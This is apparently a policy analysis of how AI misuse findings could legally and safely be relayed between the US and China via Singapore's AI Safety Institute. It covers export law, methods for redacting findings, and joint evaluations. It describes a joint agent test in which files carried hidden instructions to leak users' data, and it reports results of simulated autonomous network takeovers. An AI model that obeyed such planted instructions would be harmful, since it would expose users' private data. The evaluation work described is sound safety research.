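Suppose an American security company has an unpublished method for eliciting hacking skills from a model, and the method includes information needed to develop *intrusion software*, meaning code built to get past a computer's protections and take data or control. The company sends the method to the Singapore institute, which has agreed to pass it to a Chinese government laboratory.

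Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that such technology needs a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies. The relevant exception, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, excludes government users in a set of countries called Country Group D. China is in that group and Singapore is not, so the company could send the method to Singapore without a licence if the method stayed there.

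But the company knows that the method won't stay in the third country. The regulations treat an export that will pass through one country on its way to another as an export to the final destination. A lawyer could argue that the method does more than pass through, because the institute will study it, edit it and perhaps refuse to forward it. The drafting history gives this argument some support. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also covered items merely "intended for reexport" to a further country, and the current wording omits that phrase. No ruling seems to settle the point.

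Winning the argument would gain the company little, because American technology remains subject to the regulations wherever it is. The institute's own message to Beijing would be a re-export that the cyber exception would not cover. The rule's definition of a government user includes state-run research institutes and anyone acting on a government agency's behalf, which covers most of the Chinese bodies that test models.

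The company could not avoid the problem by sending the method and asking no questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises exporters to look for "red flags" that an item is going somewhere other than its stated destination. It also prohibits anyone from transferring or forwarding an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The bureau's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* restates this rule and applies it expressly to non-American third parties, so the institute would be exposed as well. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

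Even explaining the method to a Chinese citizen on the institute's staff generally counts as a re-export to China under the regulations. There is an exemption for permanent employees, but one version requires the institute to screen them for substantive contacts with China and certain other countries. Regular travel to China counts as a substantive contact, and the rules presume that an employee with such contacts raises a risk of diversion. The institute would therefore have the most trouble clearing the people best placed to win Beijing's trust to read the method.

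Encryption doesn't solve this either. Storing an encrypted copy in Singapore is not an export if the encryption meets the government's standards and the institute has no key. But without a key, the institute could not check the method or remove anything from it. Giving Beijing the key would require the same permission as giving it the method.

One exclusion could help with a narrower finding. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) explains that the control does not apply to technology for developing intrusion software when the sender is disclosing a vulnerability or responding to a cyber incident, even if the recipient is a government. If the company's model found a flaw in a Chinese-made router, the company could therefore tell the people responsible for fixing it without going through Singapore. A general method for finding flaws is unlikely to qualify.

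The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) say that an unpublished, ready-to-run exploit is not a controlled cybersecurity item, but information about how to develop one can be. Military exploits may fall under a separate, stricter arms regime. For other exploits, the company could face tighter controls on its explanation of an exploit than on the code itself.

The company would need a licence from the Bureau to send the method lawfully, and the State, Defense and Energy departments would also review the application. The company could first ask the Bureau for an advisory opinion on whether the method needs a licence. If it got a licence for China, it would have no legal need to send the method through Singapore.

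CAISI would be in a better position if it owned the method. According to the Bureau's answers, exports made by or on behalf of a US government agency can go without a licence, although the underlying exception has conditions about the purpose of the export. The institute's onward message might qualify if the institute were acting for CAISI. But both would need to be able to show that it was, and CAISI could no longer truthfully say that it had given China nothing.

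### Publishing the same method

Putting the method on a public website would largely solve the export problem, because the regulations do not apply to unclassified technology that its owner has made public without restricting further circulation. Anyone could then email the method to Beijing, and there would be no legal need for an intermediary. Publishing would not help with a classified method, and the company would still need the right to publish anything it had learned in confidence.

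Limited circulation doesn't count as publication under American export law. A password-protected library for approved safety institutes would be much safer than a public website, but its contents would remain subject to the regulations because its users could not pass them on freely. The law is therefore most permissive about public release, which would also reach criminals. Rather than publish a dangerous method, the company would do better to apply for a licence or share less.

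Before publication, authors may send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, or researchers doing fundamental research, if they intend to make the information public. An American scientist could probably show a draft chapter to the International AI Safety Report's writers on this basis. However, the rule names journals, magazines, newspapers and trade publications, and an intergovernmentally backed report is not obviously any of these, so the scientist would be safer relying on the clause about researchers. Neither clause would cover a confidential annex, because the exclusion applies to material meant for publication.

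A separate exclusion covers *fundamental research*, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and whose researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The exclusion ends if a laboratory decides to keep a result proprietary. Federal scientists can still qualify even when their agency reviews their work before release, which would normally help CAISI. The reported pause weakens CAISI's position, though, because the exclusion depends on researchers being free to publish, and CAISI's may not be for now.

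A similar exclusion covers work on technical standards, such as a common procedure for running a cyber test, if the parties intend to publish the standard and the technology is of low sensitivity. The company's intrusion method would be too sensitive, but a procedure for choosing control groups or reporting uncertainty almost certainly would not be, if it counted as technology at all.

### Running a new test in Singapore

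Third, the institute could produce its own finding. It would download an open model, write its own tasks and elicitation methods, run the test in Singapore and send the result to Beijing. The model's developer has already published the weights, and the new result is not of American origin. If the institute uses no controlled American technology, it generally needs no American permission. US chip rules for Singapore may affect which computers it can buy, but they don't restrict its conclusions.

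As of August 2026, the regulations still contain a rule on model weights made with advanced chips that are subject to American controls, although Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Biden-era rule that this one came from. The remaining rule concerns weights rather than test results, so it should not apply to the institute's report.

The institute can even use some controlled American technology. Under the *de minimis* rule, foreign technology that draws on controlled American technology is generally not subject to the regulations when it goes to China if the American part makes up no more than 25% of its total value. If the institute used an American method worth $200,000 in a testing package worth $1 million, the American share would be 20%, and the institute could send the package to China after filing a one-time report with the Bureau. If the whole package were worth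 $600,000, the share would be 33% and the institute would need a licence. The American method would first have to reach Singapore lawfully, and the rule makes no allowance for some technologies, including certain encryption technology.

Test methods are hard to value because nobody sells them at a listed price. The rule accepts figures based on comparable transactions or on the cost of production, so the value can be disputed. An intermediary can still provide this legal service by adding substantial work of its own rather than forwarding someone else's.

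The regulations cover some activities of US citizens anywhere in the world if they relate to the spread of biological weapons, and the 25% rule does not exempt those activities. An American biologist who helped the institute measure a model's danger would probably comply. If she helped it write a working protocol for a Chinese recipient, she could not rely on the method's Singaporean origin as a defense.

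CAISI could also prompt the new test by privately telling the institute that a particular open model deserved a biological test. That tip would hardly be information necessary for developing anything. CAISI would need to avoid naming the dangerous step and make sure that the tip came from neither classified work nor a company's confidential data. The institute could then reach its own conclusion and report it as such.

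This works only for models the institute can obtain. If CAISI's finding concerns an unreleased American model, the institute can't repeat the test without the company's help, and the problems of the first case apply again.

### A Chinese institute's unpublished result

Suppose researchers at a state-backed institute in Shanghai find that an unreleased Chinese model helps novices with one step in producing a toxin. They want Washington to know, and they consider passing the result through Singapore. They would have to check the four Chinese laws that matter most here before the result left China.

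China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secret matters in science and technology. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which arise from official duties and don't qualify as state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. The law leaves it to separate rules to say how work secrets are managed. A public research institute could plausibly treat almost any embarrassing test result as a work secret. If it did, sending the result to Singapore would be a leak, just as sending it directly to Washington would be.

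The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts the export of "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator has defined as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if leaked or misused. A result about toxins could fit, and the institute would then need to pass a security assessment before sending it. But under rules from March 2024, an institute need not apply for that assessment unless the authorities have notified it that its data is important or have publicly listed the data as such. The rules also exempt data from academic cooperation that contains no personal information or important data. On these provisions alone, the Shanghai team might be free to send its result.

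Another article of the same law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Serious breaches can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan. The Singapore institute is not such a body, and CAISI isn't obviously one either, though its parent department also enforces export law. Lawyers have debated whether "law-enforcement bodies" includes regulators with investigative powers. The article does not expressly cover a neutral recipient that later passes the data to the police. Sending the finding through Singapore probably helps with this barrier, but the researchers should not rely on it.

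The Counter-Espionage Law is more worrying because its limits are less clear. Since its 2023 revision, it has covered illegally supplying foreign organisations with documents and data related to "national security and interests", as well as state secrets and intelligence. It does not define those interests precisely. A result that the institute has properly cleared should be safe, but a researcher who acts on her own reading of the March 2024 rules takes a personal risk. Most researchers would ask for permission, and an official who received the request would have little reason to grant it.

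China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies and institutes may not export, or may export only with a licence. Additions in 2020 included speech recognition and personalised recommendation systems. The catalogue covers techniques, so a test result alone should fall outside it, but a method for fine-tuning a model might be covered. The commerce authorities issue the licences, but Asia Society notes that higher-ranking bodies such as the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, can intervene in sensitive cases. If the finding were about cyber misuse, China's vulnerability rules would also restrict giving undisclosed software flaws to foreigners other than the product's supplier.

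Publication helps less in China than in the United States. An American university team that is free to publish its unclassified results can usually do so without asking the government, and the export rules then no longer apply to those results. The Shanghai institute must review its material for secrets and clear it internally before releasing it. Once it has published lawfully, there is no need to send the finding through Singapore.

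If the Chinese model is open, a new test in Singapore avoids most of these rules because the institute would not be using data stored in China or the Shanghai team's work. The Data Security Law still covers data handling abroad that harms China's national security. An institute with no Chinese staff or offices might not worry much about that, but it probably would if it hoped to keep Beijing's trust.

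### Singapore's own law

The table shows who could give permission for each part of the journey and how much the stop in Singapore changes the need for that permission.

| Legal barrier | Who could lift it | Effect of going through Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| US classification | The agency that classified the finding | None |
| US company secrets | The laboratory | None |
| US export licence | Commerce, usually with State, Defense and Energy | None for American technology; a new Singaporean test may need no licence |
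| Chinese state and work secrets | The institute and the authorities above it | None |
| Chinese important data | The Cyberspace Administration | None |
| Chinese bar on foreign courts and police | The "competent authority", which the article does not name | Probably avoids it |
| Chinese technology catalogue | The commerce authorities | None |
| Singapore's export and secrecy laws | Singapore's government | Adds them |

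Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers the electronic transmission of sensitive technology out of the country, and Singapore Customs issues the permits. The Act's control list closely follows the international lists on which much of the American list is based. The company's intrusion method could therefore need a Singaporean permit as well as an American licence before it went to China, but a threshold judgement should need neither.

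If CAISI or the Shanghai institute gives a finding to Singapore's government in confidence, the Official Secrets Act would bar the officials and contractors who receive it from passing it on without authority. The sender would therefore be relying on the Singaporean government's decision as well as the scientists'. The Act also protects the sender, since Singapore has no general freedom of information act that would let a journalist request the file.

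Moving the relay to the United Nations would avoid Singapore's laws but raise a new question under American law. The cyber exception counts international governmental organisations as government users, and it excludes government users "of" countries in Country Group D. The rule doesn't make clear how to classify the UN, which belongs to no country. An American company would want a written answer from the Bureau before sending a controlled method to a UN panel with Chinese members.

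## Removing dangerous and secret detail from a finding

A finding that can legally be shared may still contain details that are dangerous, secret or commercially confidential. Anyone relaying it will have to sanitize it by removing those details. No government appears to have published a procedure for doing this to AI misuse findings, but the work divides fairly naturally into four steps.

### From full record to approved text

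The editor first sorts the finding into layers, from the model tested down to the raw transcripts. Real reports mix these layers. For example, the sentence "the model failed until we gave it a search tool" contains both a score and an elicitation method, which the editor has to separate before deciding what to keep.

The next step is to ask who could misuse each piece of the finding. Someone planning an attack would want the tasks and transcripts, while a rival government would gain more from the elicitation methods, which might also work on its own models. A competing company would want the scores of an unreleased model. The editor should assume that all three will eventually read the message, since the sender can't control it once it reaches the other government.

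Then the editor cuts or blurs each piece and writes down the reason for each change. Without that record, an embarrassing result could easily be removed as "dangerous". The reasons also expire at different times. A model's score may stop being a commercial secret when the model is released, while a protocol for making a toxin will still be dangerous decades later.

Finally, the owner approves the exact text to be sent. Approving a list of cuts isn't enough, because details that are harmless separately can be revealing together. Any specialist who saw a month, a country and the phrase "32-step attack" would know which institute ran the test and probably which model it tested. If the intermediary later shortens the message, the owner should see it again.

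Before Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial of AI help for beginners, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing and authorised it. Two funders each had a representative on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own industry body. That seems reasonable for a scientific paper, but a government receiving a relayed finding would want to know whether the company that made the model had a say in what was removed.

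### Ways to cut

*Redaction* means deleting a passage completely. It suits tasks and transcripts, where a partly hidden version can still be dangerous. But if a report describes nine steps of a biological task and blacks out the tenth, for example, readers learn which step the testers thought mattered most. Rewriting the passage in more general terms, such as "a routine laboratory skill", is safer because it leaves no visible gap.

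*Ranges* replace exact scores with bands, which must be wide enough to hide the exact score. If a model made ten attempts, "between 25% and 35%" can only mean three successes. The sender should also choose the bands before seeing the result, because 3 out of 10 could be reported as "under half" or "up to two thirds", which give different impressions. The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for agreeing on limits on detail in advance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the treaty let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

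A *bare verdict* says only whether the finding meets a threshold. It works if the recipient knows what the threshold is, so the sender should include its definition unless that is classified.

*Aggregating* findings, or combining them into one statement, hides individual results poorly when there are only a few contributors. Suppose a Chinese institute scores a model at 20%, an American one scores it at 60%, and the intermediary reports an average of 40%. The Chinese institute can work out the American score from the average and its own score. Even a statement that two yes-or-no verdicts agree tells each side what the other found. An intermediary would need at least two contributors whose results the recipient doesn't know, and preferably more.

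The owner could also send the test method without any results and let each side test its own models. This keeps a country's results inside that country, but the method may be more sensitive than the results.

### A simulated network attack in four versions

A published cyber result shows what a finding loses with each cut. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This result is public, but suppose it were secret and AISI wanted Beijing to know.

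The full record would identify the exact checkpoint, meaning the saved version of the model that AISI tested. It would also include the network's design, the weaknesses the testers planted in it, their prompts and software, and the transcripts of all ten attempts. A summary could keep the numbers and drop everything that would help an attacker:

> An early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Testers told it to attack, gave it network access and allowed it 100 million tokens (units of text) per attempt. Nobody defended the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the full attack.

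A blurred version would also hide the model, the tester and the scores:

> A leading AI model can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network without human help, a job that would take an expert a few days.

The bare verdict would be shorter still:

> The model has reached the threshold for autonomous cyber attack.

| Version | Could the receiver reproduce it? | Could it compare the result with its own models? | Could it act on the message? |
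|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | The test, yes; the result, only with access to Mythos | Yes, closely | Yes, but it could also reuse the attack |
| Summary | No | Roughly, if it has a similar test network | Yes, and it knows which networks are at risk |
| Blurred version | No | No | Yes, in general terms |
| Bare verdict | No | Only if both sides use the same threshold | Only if it already trusts the sender |

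China has no access to Mythos, so even the full record wouldn't let Beijing check the result. It would let Chinese testers try Chinese models on the same network, which is useful, but it would also give them a set of worked attacks. The summary leaves out the detail needed for either and keeps almost all the reasons to act. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs, and an official could justify that advice from the summary alone.

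The one-line verdict omits the limits of the test. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was already inside the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Readers who saw only the verdict might think every hospital and bank was at risk, or might dismiss the warning as exaggerated.

The summary should also include the uncertainty of the result. If the ten attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an exact 95% interval for 3 out of 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true success rate of 7%, three or more successes would happen only about one time in forty, and at 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The interval depends only on the two numbers already in the summary, so including it reveals nothing new. It also suggests that the recipient loses little from a broad band such as "under half",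 since ten attempts cannot measure the rate much more precisely.

### What pooling hides

In May 2026, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. An intermediary that wanted to hide the number of tests might pool the two results and report 9 out of 20, or 45%. The interval for that figure runs from about 23% to 68%, which is narrower than the interval for either checkpoint alone. The pooled figure looks more precise, but it averages two systems and obscures the model's improvement.

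Results of 3 and 6 out of 10 on the first network are weak evidence of improvement by themselves. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 37% of the time. A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment, provides better evidence. The earlier checkpoint never completed it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI warned that later versions of the same model can change the estimates. A message that pooled the first network's results and left out the second network would omit the change entirely.

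An intermediary can avoid this mistake only if it knows which checkpoint each tester used, so it should receive the model's identity even if it shares that with no one else.

People made this mistake with Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of a public dispute to the two checkpoints. Some commentators had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. That was close to true of the early checkpoint, and in AISI's tests GPT-5.5 also finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts. But Anthropic gave its defensive partners the stronger checkpoint. A government that received only the name "Mythos Preview" could easily prepare for the wrong version.

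Epoch AI also provides a good example of aggregation. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated that the stronger checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. An official can use an estimate in months to see how much less time there is to prepare, and the estimate doesn't describe any particular attack. The researchers could explain in an appendix how they had handled each benchmark, but an intermediary working from confidential results could not.

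Leaving out a small detail can make a result impossible to combine with others. Epoch AI could not include the result of 3 out of 10 on Cooling Tower because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps completed. That average was probably harmless, but an editor who removed it from a relayed finding would have caused the same problem.

### Two truthful summaries of a biology trial

Biological results are harder to shorten because they often depend on a small number of people succeeding. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial so far of AI help for beginners in a real biology laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus, using materials chosen for safety. The models ran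 without safety classifiers.

The main outcome was finishing a sequence of three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). In an analysis not planned before the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

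Someone with space for only one line could choose either of these:

> In the largest trial so far, beginners with AI finished the work no more often than beginners without it.

> Researchers estimate that AI makes beginners about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task.

Both sentences are true, but each is misleading by itself. The first suggests that the models are safe, but only nine of the 153 participants finished, and one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, so the trial was too small for the lower rates they saw. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

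The second sentence makes the danger sound established, but the interval includes the possibility that AI made no difference or was even a hindrance. The statistical model put the probability of any benefit at about 86%, which is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard of proof. A company defending its product would naturally pick the first sentence, and an official who wanted tighter controls on it would pick the second, without either having to lie.

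A slightly longer version avoids most of the problem:

In one trial, 4 of 77 beginners using mid-2025 models finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without AI. So few finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. A later analysis estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Newer models may help more.

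This version contains no protocol, names no organism and does not describe how participants used the models. Readers need the group sizes, the interval and the date to avoid being misled, and all three are safe to share. The main risk is that an editor will cut them to shorten the message. An owner would do well to mark them as details the intermediary may not cut.

A shared finding can safely include partial progress. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps and found that completion rates were higher in the AI group for 21 of them. From that count, a government can learn that AI may help people get further even when they don't finish. But a list of the steps with the gain at each would also be a guide to where AI helps most.

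The last sentence of the longer version also matters. The trial ended in August 2025, and the researchers caution against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could do. They also think more skilled users might get more out of the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

### Sending the test instead of the result

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Similarly, a government might share a method for testing AI models while keeping its own results secret.

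Whether it is wise to share a method depends on which part is shared. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks when rivals cooperate on AI safety research. The work could advance dangerous capabilities generally, help the rival more than the country sharing it, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give the rival an opening to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software. They weighed these risks in four areas and judged research on verification and shared protocols less challenging than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

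Verification here means technical ways of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. It mostly tests claims that someone has already made, so it need not reveal anything new. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security, and one side might build a way to fake compliance into the tools. One proposal is to develop the tools in the open and pay people to find flaws in them. Shared protocols are safer because they record what both sides already know and don't require access to the other side's models. The main danger is that governments will bend the standards towards their own interests.

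Evaluations worry them more because a good test can include a way to make the model better at the task. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which improved models' performance on many tasks and is now built into some developers' products. A numerical score for a dangerous skill could also give someone a target to train towards. They suggest rivals could begin with less sensitive tests, such as tests for false or biased content. That is sensible advice for building habits of cooperation, but it doesn't help a government that wants to share a finding about pathogens.

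Bucknall and colleagues rated only the risks of each area, not the benefits, so a shared protocol might be safe and still change very little. But the two worked examples suggest what a useful protocol would contain. Each tester would state which checkpoint was tested, the number of attempts or people, the limit on computing, whether safeguards were on and whether anyone defended the target. These rules reveal no attack and no way to improve a model, and they would have prevented most of the misreadings described above. Each side would still write its own tasks, so the scores would be only roughly comparable.

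Guest and Williams, who wrote their list of safer topics for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, share this concern about tests for offensive capabilities. They add that a country might prefer that its rival have trouble measuring its own offensive capabilities, because the rival would then find them harder to use. But a Chinese developer that couldn't measure the danger of its open model might release it without knowing it was dangerous, exposing everyone to the risk.

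Besides general pathways to misuse and lessons from testing, their list covers how developers, national governments and international bodies should manage AI risks, including red lines that nobody should cross. It also covers safety methods that do little to make a model more capable, such as detecting unusual behaviour, and ways to keep dangerous AI out of third countries, as long as participants leave out details that would help someone evade the controls. Most of this is policy or published research, so the list offers little help with sharing a particular misuse finding.

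### What even a verdict gives away

Guest and Williams also give reasons to think that editing cannot make a finding entirely safe. If a developer reveals that it has started testing for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that its models could pose that danger. A tester that shares a lesson applying only to very capable models reveals that it has one. Even spending most of a meeting on cyber attacks could suggest that the speaker has seen new evidence about them.

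A threshold judgement reveals capability much more directly. If Washington tells Beijing that an unreleased American model has reached a dangerous level of cyber attack capability, Beijing also learns what an American company can now do. Guest and Williams worry that a rival could use such information to invest in countermeasures, or act more boldly because it faces less uncertainty.

Reassuring verdicts can cause the same problem. If an institute relays "below the threshold" for five models in a row and then sends nothing about the sixth, the recipient will probably guess that the sixth reached the threshold. The institute could reduce this risk by committing in advance to report only on models that are already public, whatever the result.

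The objection is much weaker for public models, and has almost no force for an open model that the recipient can download and test. Guest and Williams also address only disclosure that a government doesn't want, and they note that countries have sometimes stabilized their relations by deliberately revealing capabilities. A government that approves the text of a verdict has decided that the warning justifies what the text reveals.

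A finding about a closed model also gives the recipient time, since AISI argues that the gap between closed and open models lets defenders prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. A verdict sent while the model is still closed might therefore be more useful to Beijing than a detailed report sent a year later, and it would also reveal more about American capabilities.

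If the owner decides that even the verdict reveals too much, it could send only defensive advice, such as installing security updates faster. But Guest and Williams point out that a sudden increase in a developer's precautions can suggest that its models have become more dangerous. Urgent advice from a government that had never offered any before would probably have the same effect.

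## Using Singapore's AI Safety Institute

Singapore is an obvious candidate for an intermediary because its government is on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, and its AI safety institute already runs tests with institutes in other countries. But there is no public evidence that the institute has ever passed a misuse finding between the United States and China, or that either government has asked it to.

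### A university centre with a government role

In May 2024, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, gave an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), the additional role of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Singapore AISI's *About Us* describes IMDA as making policy and dealing with foreign governments, while the centre does the technical work. CAISI would therefore negotiate with IMDA officials, but university scientists would read its finding.

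The centre runs on a $50 million grant from IMDA and Singapore's National Research Foundation. The grant began in October 2022, before the institute existed, and also pays for other work, such as letting companies try out technology for sharing data safely. The institute's public description gives no separate safety budget or staff number. The centre aims to train 100 researchers in digital trust, but an outsider can infer little from that about how many of them could judge a pathogen test.

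No public document appears to settle whether the institute may hold another state's confidential material. Because the institute's scientists work for a university, an American or Chinese agency would want IMDA to put them under contract first, so that the Official Secrets Act covered them. The agency would also want to know whether the university or the funders could ask to see the material.

Misuse testing is not prominent in the institute's mandate either. Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists the institute's initial interests as testing, safe model design, content assurance, and governance, and doesn't mention biology or cyber attacks. Most of its published tests examine how models behave in different languages and how well AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) protect private information. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios*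 (2026), the Singaporean and Korean institutes had agents do 12 routine jobs, such as setting up a new employee, and looked for five kinds of leak. The two institutes also used the project to share testing expertise, which a relay would need to do more extensively.

### One test in nine languages

The institute has done its largest tests with the network of safety institutes launched in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's third joint test, in 2025, was about AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants: Singapore, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, France, the European Commission, Australia, Canada and Kenya. Singapore led the work on data leakage and fraud, and the UK led on hacking.

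For leakage and fraud, the testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so an agent that agreed to steal money could not actually do so. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password.

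The larger, closed model behaved safely in only about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open one in about 23%. Pass rates had reached 99% in parts of the previous joint test, which used conversations instead of agents, but the two tests differed too much for a close comparison. Each model was also run only once per language, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

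Running the test in several countries showed how easy those scores are to misread. On data leakage, the open model passed 8 points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which handled Farsi, found that the model often failed to operate its tools and so could not carry out the hidden instructions. The team expected the model to become less safe in Farsi as it became more competent. An intermediary that passed on the score without this explanation would have suggested that the model was resisting the instructions when it was often unable to follow them.

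Two more models graded the agents' behaviour, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that they disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases. The models were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. Using such judges to compare Mandarin tests with tests in other languages could therefore make the Mandarin results look worse than they were. Human annotators also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

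### What the hacking tests revealed

Testers from the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking part on two open models, labelled E and F. They used two public sets of exercises: Intercode, with 79 tasks, and the much harder Cybench, with 40. Under one set of conditions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. The choice of exercises affected the results more than anything else the testers varied, so anyone relaying a score would have to name the exercises. Doubling each model's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely improved the results, which suggests that the token limit did not cause the low Cybench score.

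The models were also inconsistent on about half of the Intercode tasks, with each model succeeding in some of its ten attempts and failing in others. The reported score therefore depends on how attempts are counted. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Two institutes could report 30% and 97% for the same ability, and a recipient who didn't know how each had counted would think they had tested very different models.

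Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. More capable models might have found a way around these faults, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do.

The published account also appears to mix up two models. In Seah and colleagues' detailed analysis, Model E got worse as the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F barely changed. Their closing list of findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the swap. This matters little here, because the models are anonymous and the point was to learn about testing. In a relayed finding, the same mistake could attach a warning to the wrong model, and a recipient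 with only the summary could not catch it.

The participants chose to focus on methods, used public exercises or tasks written for the test, and hid the models' names. The test is good evidence that Singapore can organise difficult joint work, but it provides no evidence that the institute can keep secrets, because it did not involve any.

### Who is in the Network

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) counts ten member institutes in the Network, made up of the American institute, CAISI, and the nine that took part in the third test. The American institute helped lead the 2024 pilot, but the participant lists for the two later tests include no American body. It still had some influence on the third test, because the testers used its version of Cybench.

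China is not a member of the network and does not appear among the test participants, although the institutes tested in Mandarin. Singapore's scientists work regularly with testers from American allies and, at least formally, belong to the same network as CAISI, but they have no equivalent arrangement with Chinese testers. An official in Beijing could reasonably ask which side would hear about a finding first.

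Inviting China into the next joint test would help, but it would raise the question of who runs the models. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each test also ran it. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them on its own platform, and there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any test. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether those two institutes wanted this arrangement. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. China would probably insist on these terms, and the other members could easily agree to them only if the test used open models.

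### Two consensus documents

Singapore has had more success bringing Chinese and American experts together at its own conference. The first one, in April 2025, drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries and produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that the United States and China were both represented, along with OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who contributed, told Euronews that the Paris summit that February had left a false impression that people disagreed about AI safety.

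Participants from 13 countries met again in May 2026 to update the text. The updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), has more than 100 contributors. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and four came from American ones. Other Chinese contributors worked at Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The American contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

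The contributor list includes nobody from CAISI or any other American government body, though it gives no affiliation for a few people. British, Japanese, Korean and EU officials did contribute. The absence of American officials is a serious gap for a relay, because the conference lets Chinese testers talk to American companies but not, as far as the list shows, to American officials who could pass on government findings.

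The organisers based their first draft on the International AI Safety Report and other published research agendas. They sent it to the steering committee and all participants, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The published account of this process mentions no vote or government approval. The method works well for finding common ground, because the writers can soften or drop a sentence when someone objects. It would work badly for a disputed test result, which might matter most when one side objects to it.

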